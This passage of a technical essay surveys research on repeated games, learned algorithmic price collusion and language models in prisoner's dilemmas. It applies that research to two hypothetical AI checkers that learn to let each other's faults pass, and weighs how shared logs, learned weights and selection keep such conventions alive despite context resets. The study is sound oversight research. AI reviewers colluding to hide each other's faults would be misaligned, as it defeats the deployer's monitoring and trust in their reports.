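This average is a short-memory strategy. A cannot respond to H₁, and each round's payoffs depend only on that round's two actions, so both players get the same average payoffs if B switches to the short-memory strategy. For example, if B consults a thousand earlier rounds after a round of mutual waiving and, as a result, reports one time in ten, this is no different for A from a partner that reports at random with probability 0.1.

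*Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) shows that if the partner's strategy uses one round of memory, the best strategy for a reinforcement learner with longer memory also uses one round. Press and Dyson conclude that the player with the shorter memory determines how much memory counts in the game. Cutting one checker's recall to a single round reduces the pair to one-round play, but this gives an overseer little protection because one-round play includes the permanent trigger.

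Later work has both extended and qualified the result:

- **Single histories.** *Evolutionary consequences of behavioral diversity* (2016) points out that the payoffs match on average over all possible histories, not after any particular one. At a given moment, B may act quite differently from its short-memory substitute.
- **Other games.** LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity*, extend the result to players who discount the future and to games whose conditions change between rounds. The short-memory player must be able to update its memory from what it already held and the latest round.
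- **Several partners.** The right short-memory substitute depends on the partner. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (2019) compared a longer-memory strategy with the best one-round strategy against 152 pairs of opponents that had one-round memories. The longer-memory strategy never did worse and often did better, perhaps because older history helps to identify the opponent.
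- **Three or more players.** *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall* describes how players with long recall can coordinate in ways that a player with shorter recall cannot detect, and so push its payoff below its usual minimax. According to *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, the extent of this coordination is at most proportional to the ratio of their recall lengths.

An agent can sometimes remember less than its partner without lowering its payoff. In *Can I afford to remember less than you?*, Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2025) proved that if the partner reacts only to the agent's last n actions, the agent has a best response that uses only its own last n−1 actions. They assumed that the agent's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on its own action and another that depends on its partner's. The checkers' payoffs do not have this form, because R+P (3+1) does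 not equal T+S (5+0).

Press and Dyson's result is about what one player can gain from extra memory, not which conventions are likely to form. In the evolutionary models of *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025), longer memory promotes cooperation, and the effect grows as the continuation probability rises. Short interactions produce too little history for longer memory to help.

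### Records outside the agent

An agent with no memory can still follow a trigger strategy if it can observe what happened last. In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) model firms that know only the current state of the market and the previous period's prices, which are public. A firm can keep its price high if every firm's previous price was high, and otherwise charge the competitive price. The public prices include the firm's own, so it does not need to remember anything to follow this strategy. Chica and colleagues show that this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the firms are patient enough. Charging the high price whatever the others do is generally not an equilibrium, so the firms have to check the previous period's prices.

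A ticket history can do the same for the checkers. Suppose the operator clears both contexts after every review, but each checker reads the last closed ticket before it starts. If the ticket shows what both checkers did, they have one round of recall. If they can read the whole history, their recall is unlimited, even though neither has stored anything.

The record must also be hard to falsify. If A can edit a shared file on its own, A can report B's fault and then delete the entry, so B's threat no longer deters A. A log that neither agent can alter gives an overseer a better audit trail but also makes the agents' threats more reliable.

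A convention is harder to sustain when the record of a breach can disappear. Suppose a shared file holds the only record, both checkers waive when the file shows no breach, and an entry survives from one round to the next with probability s. The punishment continues only while the entry survives, so δs replaces δ and the condition becomes δs ≥ 0.5. At s = 0.9, the checkers need a δ of at least about 0.56. If s is 0.5 or less, no δ below 1 is high enough.

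If the operator instead clears every record at a time both agents know, nothing they did before can affect later rounds. The round before each clearing then works like a known last round, with the same exceptions. Clearing only A's memory achieves much less, because if B still remembers a breach, B reports in the next round and A can then infer the state of the convention from B's behaviour.

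## Pricing algorithms that learn high prices with little memory or none

In theory, agents that remember only one round can sustain a convention, but they may never learn one. Economists have studied this mainly with simulated sellers, because their prices are easy to compare with the competitive level. The debate began with *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which two learning algorithms set prices in the same market without communicating. Both ended up charging well above the competitive price, and economists still disagree about whether a threat of punishment kept their prices high.

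High prices in these simulations benefit the sellers' owners and harm their customers, unlike the checkers' leniency, which is collusion against a deployer. Similar learning could produce either outcome.

### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

In each period, both sellers choose one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Each unit costs them 1. Customers regard the two products as similar but not identical, so a seller that undercuts the other gains customers without taking all of them. At prices p₁ and p₂, seller 1 sells

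q₁ = exp(4(2−p₁)) / [exp(4(2−p₁)) + exp(4(2−p₂)) + 1]

and earns (p₁−1)q₁. If the sellers met only once, the Nash equilibrium price would be about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, is about 1.93. By this formula, each seller earns about 0.22 per period at the Nash price and 0.34 at the monopoly price.

Before choosing, each seller sees the current state, which consists of the two prices from the previous period. There are 15 × 15 = 225 states. The sellers use Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each state. Here the table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. When a seller charges p in state s, earns profit π and arrives in state s′, it updates a single entry:

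new Q(s, p) = (1−α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)], with the maximum taken over all prices p′.

The learning rate α, here 0.15, sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate in square brackets. That estimate is the profit just earned plus the highest value in the next state's row multiplied by the discount factor δ = 0.95. For example, if the entry is 6.00, the profit is 0.30 and the highest value in the next state's row is 6.20, the new estimate is 0.30 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.19. The entry then rises to about 6.03.

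A seller usually charges the price with the highest value in the current row, but sometimes it explores by picking a price at random. The chance of exploring falls as exp(−βt), where t is the number of periods so far and β is 0.000004 in the main experiment. Sellers pick at random every time at the start, about 14% of the time after 500,000 periods, and about 2% of the time after a million. Calvano and colleagues ended a run when neither seller's highest-valued price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods.

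Over 1,000 runs, the average collusion index, which they computed from profits, was 0.85. It was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues did not treat high prices as proof of collusion, because a seller that has never discovered a profitable price cut will also keep its price high. Once the sellers had settled, they forced one to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would maximize its profit in that period, then let both sellers follow their tables again. The rival cut its price in the next period, and both prices climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the seller that made the cut lost more in later profit than it had gained.

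This looks like a finite punishment, except that prices recover gradually. The permanent trigger never appeared. While sellers explore, one of them soon cuts its price by chance, and under a permanent trigger that cut would leave both stuck in punishment.

In the December 2019 version of the paper, Calvano and colleagues tabulated the response to price cuts of different sizes. When the sellers had been charging 1.78, the rival lowered its price by 13% on average, whether the cut was to 1.74 or to 1.43. After the smaller cut, the seller that made it lowered its own price by a further 11%. They argue that this overshooting would be hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to a resting point, but makes sense as punishment.

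Varying memory and discounting further supported that reading. Sellers that could not see past prices, and so could not punish, scored little more than the roughly 0.12 they would get by rounding up from the Nash price, which was not on the coarse price grid. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor δ, the index fell smoothly and reached 0.16 at δ = 0.35. Theory predicts a fall, because the threat of permanent punishment can sustain the monopoly price only if δ is at least about 0.4. However, profits started falling while δ was still well above that threshold, and they rose slightly again at very low δ. Calvano and colleagues think they rose because δ also affects how fast the sellers learn.

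### An audit of the punishment

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers. They trained each pair for two million periods, then switched off learning and exploration and tested the finished tables. Their price-based collusion index averaged 0.669. If both sellers charge the same price, this corresponds to a profit index of about 0.87 under the demand formula, so the replication closely matches the original.

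As usual in these experiments, the rival responded to the forced cut by lowering its own price (in 1,013 pairs), and prices returned to their earlier pattern (in 1,006). But when one seller was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other also cut its price in 960 pairs, typically from about 1.78 to 1.51. Epivent and Lambin had already reported this response to a price increase in 2024. A rival's cut after a cut is therefore weak evidence that the rival is punishing undercutting. Punishment is still possible, because a rule that punishes any departure from the usual price, up or down, can be part of an equilibrium.

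The return to high prices is weak evidence too. With learning off, each table gives one price for each state, so the current state determines the next one. From any starting point, the sellers eventually repeat either one pair of prices or a cycle of pairs, called an attractor. In 914 pairs of sellers (89%), all 225 states led to the same attractor, so prices would have returned there after any disturbance. In the original experiment, every state led to the long-run prices in 92% of runs. Calvano and colleagues took this as a sign that the sellers systematically restart cooperation.

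Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared the trained pairs with pairs that had randomly filled tables. Prices returned in 70% of trials with random tables, after about 14 periods, and in 99% of trials with trained tables, after about 5. Training therefore makes the return faster and more reliable, but prices often return without it.

The sellers deter each other only if even the best possible deviation is unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held each rival's finished table fixed and calculated the most profitable response to it, which could keep exploiting the rival's reactions for as long as that was profitable. This response raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average, whereas a single-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing a best response, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair.

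Calvano and colleagues had reached a very different conclusion, that even a clever opponent could gain little from exploiting the trained sellers. In about half of their runs, both sellers played a best response along the usual path of prices, and the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that the earlier calculation covered only a change to one price, followed by a return to the learned strategy. Training may also explain part of the difference. When they trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the best deviation gained 10.4%, though five pairs are too few to establish the size of the effect.

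The sellers could have learned a real punishment rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such rules by hand in tables of the same size. One has the seller punish for as long as its rival undercuts. The other has it punish permanently, using its own last price to keep track of the punishment, much as a checker can store the state of a convention in its last action.

They also paired the trained sellers with a scripted opponent that used a permanent trigger strategy, starting at a cooperative price and ending cooperation for good once undercut. Within four periods, 77% of the sellers had undercut it. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the sellers had never met such an opponent and could not learn from the punishment.

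Sellers may miss profitable deviations because their exploration fades. Late in training, they rarely leave the states around their usual prices, so many entries in each table are based on a few old trials. A finer price grid spreads the same amount of exploration over more states, which weakened coordination. With training fixed at two million periods, the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100. Calvano and colleagues, who let each run continue until behaviour settled, still found a profit index of 0.70 with 100 prices.

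The coordination also depended on the partner. In the stranger test, which pairs agents that did not train together, the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134 over 2,000 random matchings. The index was about as low (0.138) when the two agents came from different pairs that had settled on the same price, so disagreement over the price level cannot explain the fall. Eschenbaum and colleagues had found a similar fall on a grid of 20 prices.

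Calvano and colleagues had also rematched their sellers, but with learning switched on. The profit index first fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, close to the audit's 0.134 when that figure is converted to profits. The index then rose quickly, and the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, at somewhat lower profits than before. New partners therefore disrupt a learned convention, but sellers that keep learning can form another.

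### Whether the sellers really punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, the original team, defend the opposing reading in their 2023 paper *Algorithmic Collusion*. They distinguish random exploration from mechanical exploration, in which very high starting values make an algorithm try one price after another. They maintain that sellers that explore at random learn "genuinely collusive strategies". According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, they base this claim on the response to forced price cuts and on the effect of the discount factor.

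The audit weakens the first of those arguments, since a forced price increase provokes the same response. The discount factor is also weaker evidence than it looks. Xu and Zhao (2026), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, found that high prices break down much faster at a low δ even among sellers that have no record of past prices and therefore cannot punish.

However, a single attractor explains why prices return but not why they first fall so far, so the overshooting is still evidence for punishment. Both teams find that a one-period price cut is rarely profitable. The remaining dispute is whether that is enough to call the behaviour a punishment scheme when a longer deviation would be profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso limit their claims to table-based Q-learning in this one market, with δ = 0.95 and a 15-price grid, and leave open whether sellers that use neural networks learn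 to punish.

### Sellers that cannot see past prices

A memoryless Q-learner has no states, so it stores only one value for each price. It cannot react to what its rival did in the last period, yet several studies have found such sellers charging high prices. *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) suggests that they need lasting exploration to charge high prices, and the near-competitive sellers in the original experiment fit that account. But *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition* (Xu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) found high prices among memoryless sellers whose exploration faded. Those sellers offered identical products, so the type of market may also matter.

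Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza proposed one explanation they call spontaneous coupling. An agent's payoff from an action depends on what the other agent is doing at the time, so two agents that learn together develop correlated estimates.

This can mislead the two checkers if they happen to switch between waiving and reporting at about the same time. Each then records about 3 for waiving, because its partner was usually waiving too, and about 1 for reporting, because its partner was usually reporting. Waiving appears better, although reporting would earn more whatever the partner did. This happens without either checker threatening the other or remembering the previous round.

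Exploration can correct the error. A checker that reports at random while its partner waives gets 5, and enough of these trials raise its estimate for reporting. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) reports that Banchio and Mantegazza derived a limit on the exploration rate above which collusion disappears. Below that limit, agents can keep returning to cooperation. Compte describes a typical pattern in which spells of joint cooperation raise both agents' estimates. Disorganised spells then lower and realign the estimates, which helps the agents resume cooperation together.

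Banchio and Mantegazza's analysis uses a continuous-time approximation that holds as the learning rate approaches zero. Xu and Zhao found that simulations with ordinary learning rates often give different results. The approximation predicts more cooperation when agents explore less, but in a simulated prisoner's dilemma, reducing the exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.00001 lowered cooperation unless an agent gained very little by defecting.

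### Why high prices are slow to fall

Xu and Zhao studied games in which the cheaper seller takes the whole market. They proved that when memoryless sellers never explore, any price they both charge can last indefinitely if each seller's estimate for that price is higher than its estimate for every other price. If the sellers keep exploring at a small constant rate, high prices eventually fail. As that rate approaches zero, the long-run share of time that the sellers spend away from the Nash price also approaches zero.

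The proof compares how many chance deviations it takes to leave each resting point. One suitable deviation is enough to move the sellers away from any shared high price, and a chain of such moves leads to the Nash price. Leaving the Nash price for good takes at least two deviations at once. If each seller explores once in a thousand periods, both explore at the same time only about once in a million periods.

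Prices can still take an extremely long time to fall, because exploration also inflates the estimated value of unprofitable prices. Suppose customers will pay up to 1, the goods cost nothing to make and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Two sellers that share the market at a price of 1 each earn 0.5 per period, so each values that price at 0.5/(1−0.9) = 5. If one seller tries a price of 0.2, it wins every customer and earns 0.2. Charging 0.2 permanently would be worth at most 0.2/(1−0.9) = 2. But the update moves the estimated value of charging 0.2 towards 0.2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7, because it is calculated as if the seller will return to a price of 1 in the next period.

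These inflated estimates interrupt price wars. The sellers undercut each other until one reaches a low price whose estimated value is too high. As that seller keeps earning little, the estimate falls below those of other prices, and both sellers may jump back up. If they land on the same high price, they can stay there until the next suitable deviation. Each jump lowers the estimate for at least one low price, so the sellers would eventually run out of inflated estimates if exploration did not keep restoring them. Xu and Zhao compare the process to a random walk that ends only when it reaches the Nash price.

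A higher δ inflates the estimates more, and in the simulations the time to reach the Nash price grew faster than exponentially with δ. The sellers reached that price in a manageable time if at least one of them never explored unprofitable prices.

The long-run result therefore gives customers little protection in practice. It requires the algorithms to keep exploring forever, but in most simulations exploration fades, and a firm that trains a pricing algorithm and then freezes it stops exploration altogether. In both cases, prices can get stuck before they have time to fall.

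High prices can also persist when exploration continues. Conjeaud lets the owners of two memoryless algorithms choose constant exploration rates, each to maximise its own long-run average profit. In every equilibrium, both earn more than the competitive profit, because an owner can always do so by choosing not to explore. If the rival explores, the non-exploring algorithm settles on the competitive price and gains whenever the rival randomly tries a higher one. If neither explores, both still average more than the competitive profit. The two papers differ because Xu and Zhao let exploration become vanishingly rare, while Conjeaud's owners choose their rates to maximise their own profits. In Conjeaud's simulations, they tend to explore more than would maximise their joint profit, which reduces collusion without ending it.

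A different update rule can stop sellers from learning high prices in some markets. If a seller can work out what every other price would have earned against its rival's actual price, it can update its estimates for all prices at once. Xu and Zhao proved that, in the class of games they studied, memoryless sellers that do this always reach the Nash price, even without exploration. The result may not hold in games with several equilibria. Xu and Zhao cite an auction study in which the same change reduced competition.

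### When one round of memory lowers prices

Xu and colleagues divided customers into one to four segments and let two Q-learners set a price for each segment, with or without memory. In the version with memory, the sellers also saw both prices from the previous period and the previous customer's segment. Over 100 runs, collusion with memory was "much lower than that without memory". If punishment were the main cause of high prices, adding memory should have raised prices instead.

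This does not show that recall itself makes sellers compete. On the 20-price grid in the memory runs, recording two past prices multiplies the number of states by 20 × 20 = 400, even with a single segment. Xu and colleagues report no matching increase in exploration, so each entry in the table would have had far fewer trials. Calvano and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added a third seller, which also enlarges the table. The profit index was 0.64 with the original exploration schedule and close to 0.75 when they let the sellers explore more and learn more slowly. To isolate the effect of memory, an experiment would have to give each entry the same number of trials with and without memory.

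### What removing memory takes away

If an operator deletes past prices from a seller's input, the seller can no longer respond to a particular price cut, and so cannot use a trigger strategy, unless it can infer the cut from something else it observes. The seller still has its value estimates, which are also a form of persistent memory. The operator would have to reset or retrain the seller to remove their influence.

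A memoryless seller may keep its high price with new partners more easily than one with memory, because once it stops learning, it charges the same price whatever its rival does. The sellers in the audit behaved differently with strangers because their prices depended on states that the new pairing changed. A new rival can still undercut a fixed high price, but the rival's own price may also be fixed and high.

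An overseer who looks only for threats will therefore miss some of the ways prices stay high. Xu and colleagues note that an auditor can check whether a pricing algorithm stores past prices, or whether it gives weight to future rewards when nothing in its environment requires it to. The second check is less useful when customers vary, because the owner can say the algorithm needs to look ahead to learn about them.

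## Episode length in training and in use

Calvano and colleagues simulated sellers in a market with no end. Most training and most deployments end, and backward induction suggests that collusion should break down when agents know when the end will come. "Episode length" can mean three different things, and whether collusion breaks down depends partly on which of them the deployer fixes.

The length of the training episode determines which later gains and losses count for or against an action. The length of the deployment episode limits how much of its earlier interactions an agent can see and respond to. The third length, the stated horizon, is how long the interaction will last according to the agent's instructions or inputs.

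Suppose a developer trains two checkers on single reviews, the operator clears their contexts once a week, and every prompt mentions that the contract ends on Friday. In training, a checker that waived a fault earned only that review's reward. In use, each checker can see up to a week of its partner's behaviour and respond to it. The effect of the Friday deadline depends on how the model uses that information. The deployer can change the length of the training episode, the time between context resets or the stated end date without changing the other two.

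### A market that closes after twenty steps

Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, studied a market with a known end. Two airlines sell seats for the same route on the same day. Sales run for 20 steps and close at departure, and then a new episode starts with empty planes. At each step, each airline chooses one of 15 prices. Both can see the latest prices, how many seats each has left and the current step number.

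Customers choose between the airlines by the same demand formula as in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, but each airline has a limited stock, equal to 440 seats per step. If one sells out, its customers can buy from the other. The limit raises the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.69, because an airline that undercuts its rival cannot serve everyone it attracts. The monopoly price stays at about 1.93. Friedrich and colleagues' price and sales figures imply that an airline earns about 305 per step at the competitive price and 338 at the monopoly price. Full collusion would raise profits by only about 11%, compared with about 50% in the market without stock limits.

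By backward induction, the airlines should charge the competitive price from the first step.

Friedrich and colleagues trained 100 pairs of airlines with each of two common algorithms, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). DQN works like Q-learning but replaces the table of values with a neural network, which can also estimate values for states that did not occur in training. PPO trains a network that gives the probability of choosing each price, and gradually raises the probability of prices that earned more than expected. The PPO pairs trained for 1,000 episodes and the DQN pairs for 50,000.

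Early in training, both kinds of airline chose prices largely at random. The best reply to a random rival is to price competitively, so they first learned to compete. As the randomness faded, prices rose together and then levelled off. Over the last tenth of training, the profit-based collusion index averaged 0.43 for PPO and 0.23 for DQN. If both airlines gain equally, these figures correspond to profits about 5% and 2.5% above the competitive level.

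Calvano and colleagues' sellers reached 0.85, but they used a plain average of the two sellers' gains. Friedrich and colleagues combine the gains in a way that gives less weight to lopsided outcomes. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ measure how far each airline's profit has moved from the competitive level (0) to the monopoly level (1), the index is

((√Δ₁ + √Δ₂)/2)².

Gains of 0.1 each give an index of 0.1, whereas gains of 0 and 0.2 give only 0.05.

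### Signalling within an episode and learning across many

The DQN airlines started each episode at fairly low prices, raised them together over the first steps, and cut them near the end. Friedrich and colleagues interpret the early rise as signalling, in which each airline's increase encourages the other to follow.

The PPO airlines began each episode with high prices, gradually undercut each other, then returned to a high level by the end. They must have learned the high opening price over many earlier episodes, because nothing had yet happened in the current one that could serve as a signal. The pricing pattern does not depend on the algorithm alone, however. When Friedrich and colleagues removed the stock limits, the DQN airlines also opened high, but they still cut their prices near the end.

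Collusion therefore broke down only in the last few steps. The DQN airlines had learned that a late price cut goes unpunished, but not that this removes the reason for restraint in earlier steps. Friedrich and colleagues think agents are unlikely to discover the whole chain of reasoning through random exploration. The students in Embrey and colleagues' experiments also cooperated until a late round and then defected.

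It is less clear whether punishment held the prices up. Friedrich and colleagues forced one DQN airline to cut its price at step 1 or step 9. The rival reacted only slightly, and both soon returned to their earlier prices. Over the whole episode, the airline that cut its price neither gained nor lost, and the other lost 0.2%, so the reaction was just enough to cancel the gain from the cut. A rival's lower price after a forced cut is also weak evidence of punishment, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed for Q-learning. The PPO airlines also undercut a rival that had priced higher.

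The trained DQN networks offer somewhat better evidence. In the middle of an episode, an airline tended to return to a high price after cutting its own, but it undercut its rival slightly if the rival had made the cut. Near the end of the episode, it punished the rival's cuts more strongly. This pattern is consistent with a convention of punishing price cuts, though it does not show that the most profitable deviation would fail.

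### Longer episodes and hidden clocks

Friedrich and colleagues also varied the number of steps per episode, training 40 pairs at each length. Longer episodes produced more collusion with both algorithms, although the prices of the two DQN airlines converged less reliably. They attribute the increase in collusion to the greater opportunity for punishment.

The result has simpler explanations. A longer episode gives airlines that start with low prices more time at the high price, and it reduces the effect of a final spell of competition on the average. Suppose the index is 0.3 in every step except the last four, where it is 0. The average is 0.24 over 20 steps and 0.27 over 40, even though the airlines behave no differently before the end. The experiment is good evidence that longer training episodes can raise collusion in this market, but it does not show why.

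In another test, which hid the step number from the airlines, the index fell from 0.43 to 0.36 for PPO and from 0.23 to 0.19 for DQN. Collusion should have increased, because agents that don't know which step is last can't use backward induction from it. However, the airlines could still see how many seats they had left, so they probably had a rough idea of how much of the episode remained.

The number of episodes run in parallel during training mattered more than the episodes' time limit. To speed up training, developers often run many copies of an episode at once and update the network on all of them together. When Friedrich and colleagues used a very large number of copies, the PPO airlines soon converged to competitive prices and stayed there, probably because mixing so many different episodes hid the rival's underlying policy, so each airline learned only the competitive reply.

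### How weights connect separate episodes

Each new episode resets the airlines' stocks and prices but not their network weights. Suppose both airlines happen to charge high prices at the start of episode 500 and earn well. Training then makes each slightly more likely to open with high prices. In episode 501 they act on the changed weights, although neither can see anything that happened in episode 500. Over hundreds of episodes, they can build up a convention that applies from the first step of each episode.

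Two checkers that learned in training to let each other's faults pass can do so in their first review after deployment. Clearing their contexts every evening removes the record of particular reviews but not the learned habit.

Retaliation can also carry over into the next episode. If airline A undercuts B in episode 500, training may lead B to charge less in episode 501, which costs A money. But A's algorithm adds up reward only within each episode, so it does not count that loss against the price cut in episode 500. A convention can therefore persist in the weights between episodes even though this gives neither agent an incentive to protect it for the sake of later episodes. Such an incentive can arise if another part of the training process evaluates agents over a longer span.

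### Rewards that reach into later episodes

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) was an early demonstration of this with very simple learners. In the paper, an incentive is hidden if the learner would not pick up the rewarded behaviour no matter how long it trained. Changing the training process can reveal the incentive, even if the reward stays the same.

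In one of their tests, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the reward by 0.5 in the current step and raises it by 1 in the next. The basic algorithm optimised only for the current reward, so it learned to defect, as expected.

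Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training, which trains a group of learners in parallel and scores them at regular intervals. It replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The rewards and the basic algorithm stayed the same, but large groups now often learned to cooperate. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per step, while one that always defects gets −0.5. The outer loop therefore copied the cooperators, even though each act of cooperation lowered their reward in that step.

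The effect was stronger in larger groups, and also with shorter intervals, because these gave the outer loop more chances to copy. It appeared even when each interval was one step long, because a learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating one step ago, so its current score includes the benefit. To separate the influence of this earlier cooperation from the effect of a longer span, Krueger and colleagues tried a different outer loop, which adjusted the learners' weights to maximise the total reward over a set number of steps. Cooperation then appeared only if the total covered more than one step.

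Even plain Q-learning, with no outer loop, failed the test in three of five runs. The learner gave no weight to future rewards but still cooperated about 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous move, so it mostly recorded rewards of 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting, which made cooperating look better. Memoryless pricing algorithms can make a similar mistake when their estimates become correlated with a rival's.

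Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. Each learner moves to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. Defecting then scores 0.5 more than cooperating, whatever the previous learner did, so cooperators should no longer have an advantage in the outer loop. Swapping brought cooperation close to its original level in most settings, but cooperation still reached 20% in a group of ten learners with one-step intervals.

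Swapping recommenders between environments did not solve the problem in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation, where the outer loop made both the audience and its interests change faster. In this simulation, showing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked the recommendations visited less often.

None of these tests measured collusion. Cooperating with one's own future self harms nobody, and the recommenders influenced users, not other recommenders. But the selection effect could apply to the checkers. Suppose a developer trains several versions of a checker on single reviews and each month keeps the version that earned the most. If every version works with a copy of itself, one that always waives earns 3 per review and one that always reports earns 1. The developer then keeps the version that waives, although reporting earns more in any given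 review. If the developer instead compares the versions with the same mix of partners, the version that reports scores higher.

### Learning to infer what a partner will do

Developers can also reward long interactions directly, by training an agent on long episodes in which it sees everything that has happened so far. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, did this with small recurrent neural networks, which process a game one round at a time. The networks played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, mutual cooperation gave each player 1 point and mutual defection gave 0. A player that defected on a cooperator got 2, and the cooperator lost 1.

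Each network played half of its games against another learning network and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy that reacted only to the previous round. Only the partner's behaviour indicated which kind it was. The learning networks came to cooperate with each other under two different training methods.

The networks learned to cooperate only when they were uncertain who their partner was and trained with a variety of partners. When Weis and colleagues told the networks at the start of each game who their partner was, training ended in mutual defection. The same happened when the networks trained only with other learners.

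Weis and colleagues explain the result by building it up in stages. They first trained a network against fixed strategies alone. It learned to identify the strategy it faced and switch to the best reply within the same game. They then froze this network and trained a second one against it. The second network learned extortion, a strategy Press and Dyson had described, in which the extorter makes cooperation its partner's best option but takes the larger share of the benefits. With one training method, the extorting network earned about 1.25 per round, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

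Finally, they trained two extorting networks against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within the game, and training then reinforced the cooperation in their weights. With one of the methods, however, some pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

The networks therefore adapted quickly within an episode, by responding to what the partner had done so far, and more slowly across episodes, as their weights changed. In a one-round episode, they would have no earlier moves to infer anything from, but Weis and colleagues used 100 rounds throughout, so their results do not show how long an episode has to be. The networks cooperated even though the episodes had a fixed end. Weis and colleagues treat 100 rounds as close enough to an endless game for networks this small, much as a machine with too few states cannot count to the last round. A more capable model might be able to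 count that far.

The experiment also limits what one can conclude from the airlines that competed after training on many parallel episodes. With one of Weis and colleagues' methods, the networks played 20,000 games between updates and still learned to cooperate. They could recognise a partner's policy from the current game's history, so they did not need a small batch of similar episodes.

Weis and colleagues present this as a promising way to train cooperative agents, and nobody outside their game loses from the cooperation. But the checkers could use the same skill to discover which partners return a favour. Weis and colleagues expect the mechanism to carry over to large language models, because these models already adapt to what they read in context and train on very varied material, but they did not test this.

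### Language models that know the last round

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers, the newest from early 2026. The test included a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the checkers' game. Each round's prompt gave the rules, the total number of rounds and the full history, and used neutral labels for the two moves. The models played against each other and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat.

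Their behaviour fell into three broad patterns:

- Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in 99–100% of first rounds and still did so in 56% and 57% of last rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar, at 59% in the last round.
- Gemini 3 Pro started at 87%, stayed above 54% up to round nine and fell to exactly 0% in round ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell to 0% in the last round.
- GPT-5 Nano cooperated in less than 3% of cases in every round.

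Affonso reads earlier experiments as showing that people typically cooperate in 10–20% of last rounds, but the experienced students in Embrey and colleagues' study did so less often.

The best reply to a partner that follows a trigger strategy is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, and the Gemini models came close to this. In their written reasoning, they often mentioned trust and reputation up to round nine, then turned to strategy and defection in round ten. The sharp drop in cooperation is good evidence that these models used the stated horizon, but they applied backward induction to only one round.

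Why the Claude models kept cooperating is less clear. Affonso suggests that they value cooperation in itself, since their reasoning mentioned fairness even in the last round, but acknowledges that they may just not apply backward induction to the decision. The published rates combine games against many kinds of opponent, including some that always defect, so part of the decline from nearly 100% to 57% may be a response to earlier defections rather than to the approaching end. Affonso did not run the same game with an open-ended horizon, which would have helped to separate these two effects.

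Smaller and older models may not respond to the end of a game at all. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a model family from 2024, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models played a game in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing a token helps the group but costs the contributor 0.6 tokens.

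The instruction-tuned version of the largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more per round when the prompt described an indefinite game than when it described a finite one. But when the prompt identified the last round, its contribution fell at only one of five temperature settings, and Teo treats that drop as noise. The horizon had no effect on the smaller models' contributions. In the comparison data, people's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens per round, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose.

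Teo interprets this with level-k theory, which classifies players by how many steps of reasoning they take about each other. A level-0 player does not think strategically, and a player at each higher level gives the best reply to the level below. On Teo's account, the models retrieve a level of play that fits the type of game and keep to it, without working backwards from the end. That fits the Qwen results, but the sudden drop in the Gemini models suggests that more capable models can also respond to a particular round.

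### Language models that know only the odds

When matches end at random, the horizon is stated as a probability. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments with the checkers' payoffs and told the models how likely each match was to end after any round. Most of the opponents were fixed strategies. After each of five phases, the more successful players became more common. The table shows how often two models cooperated and the expected match length, given a 30-round cap.

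| Chance of ending after each round | Expected rounds | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
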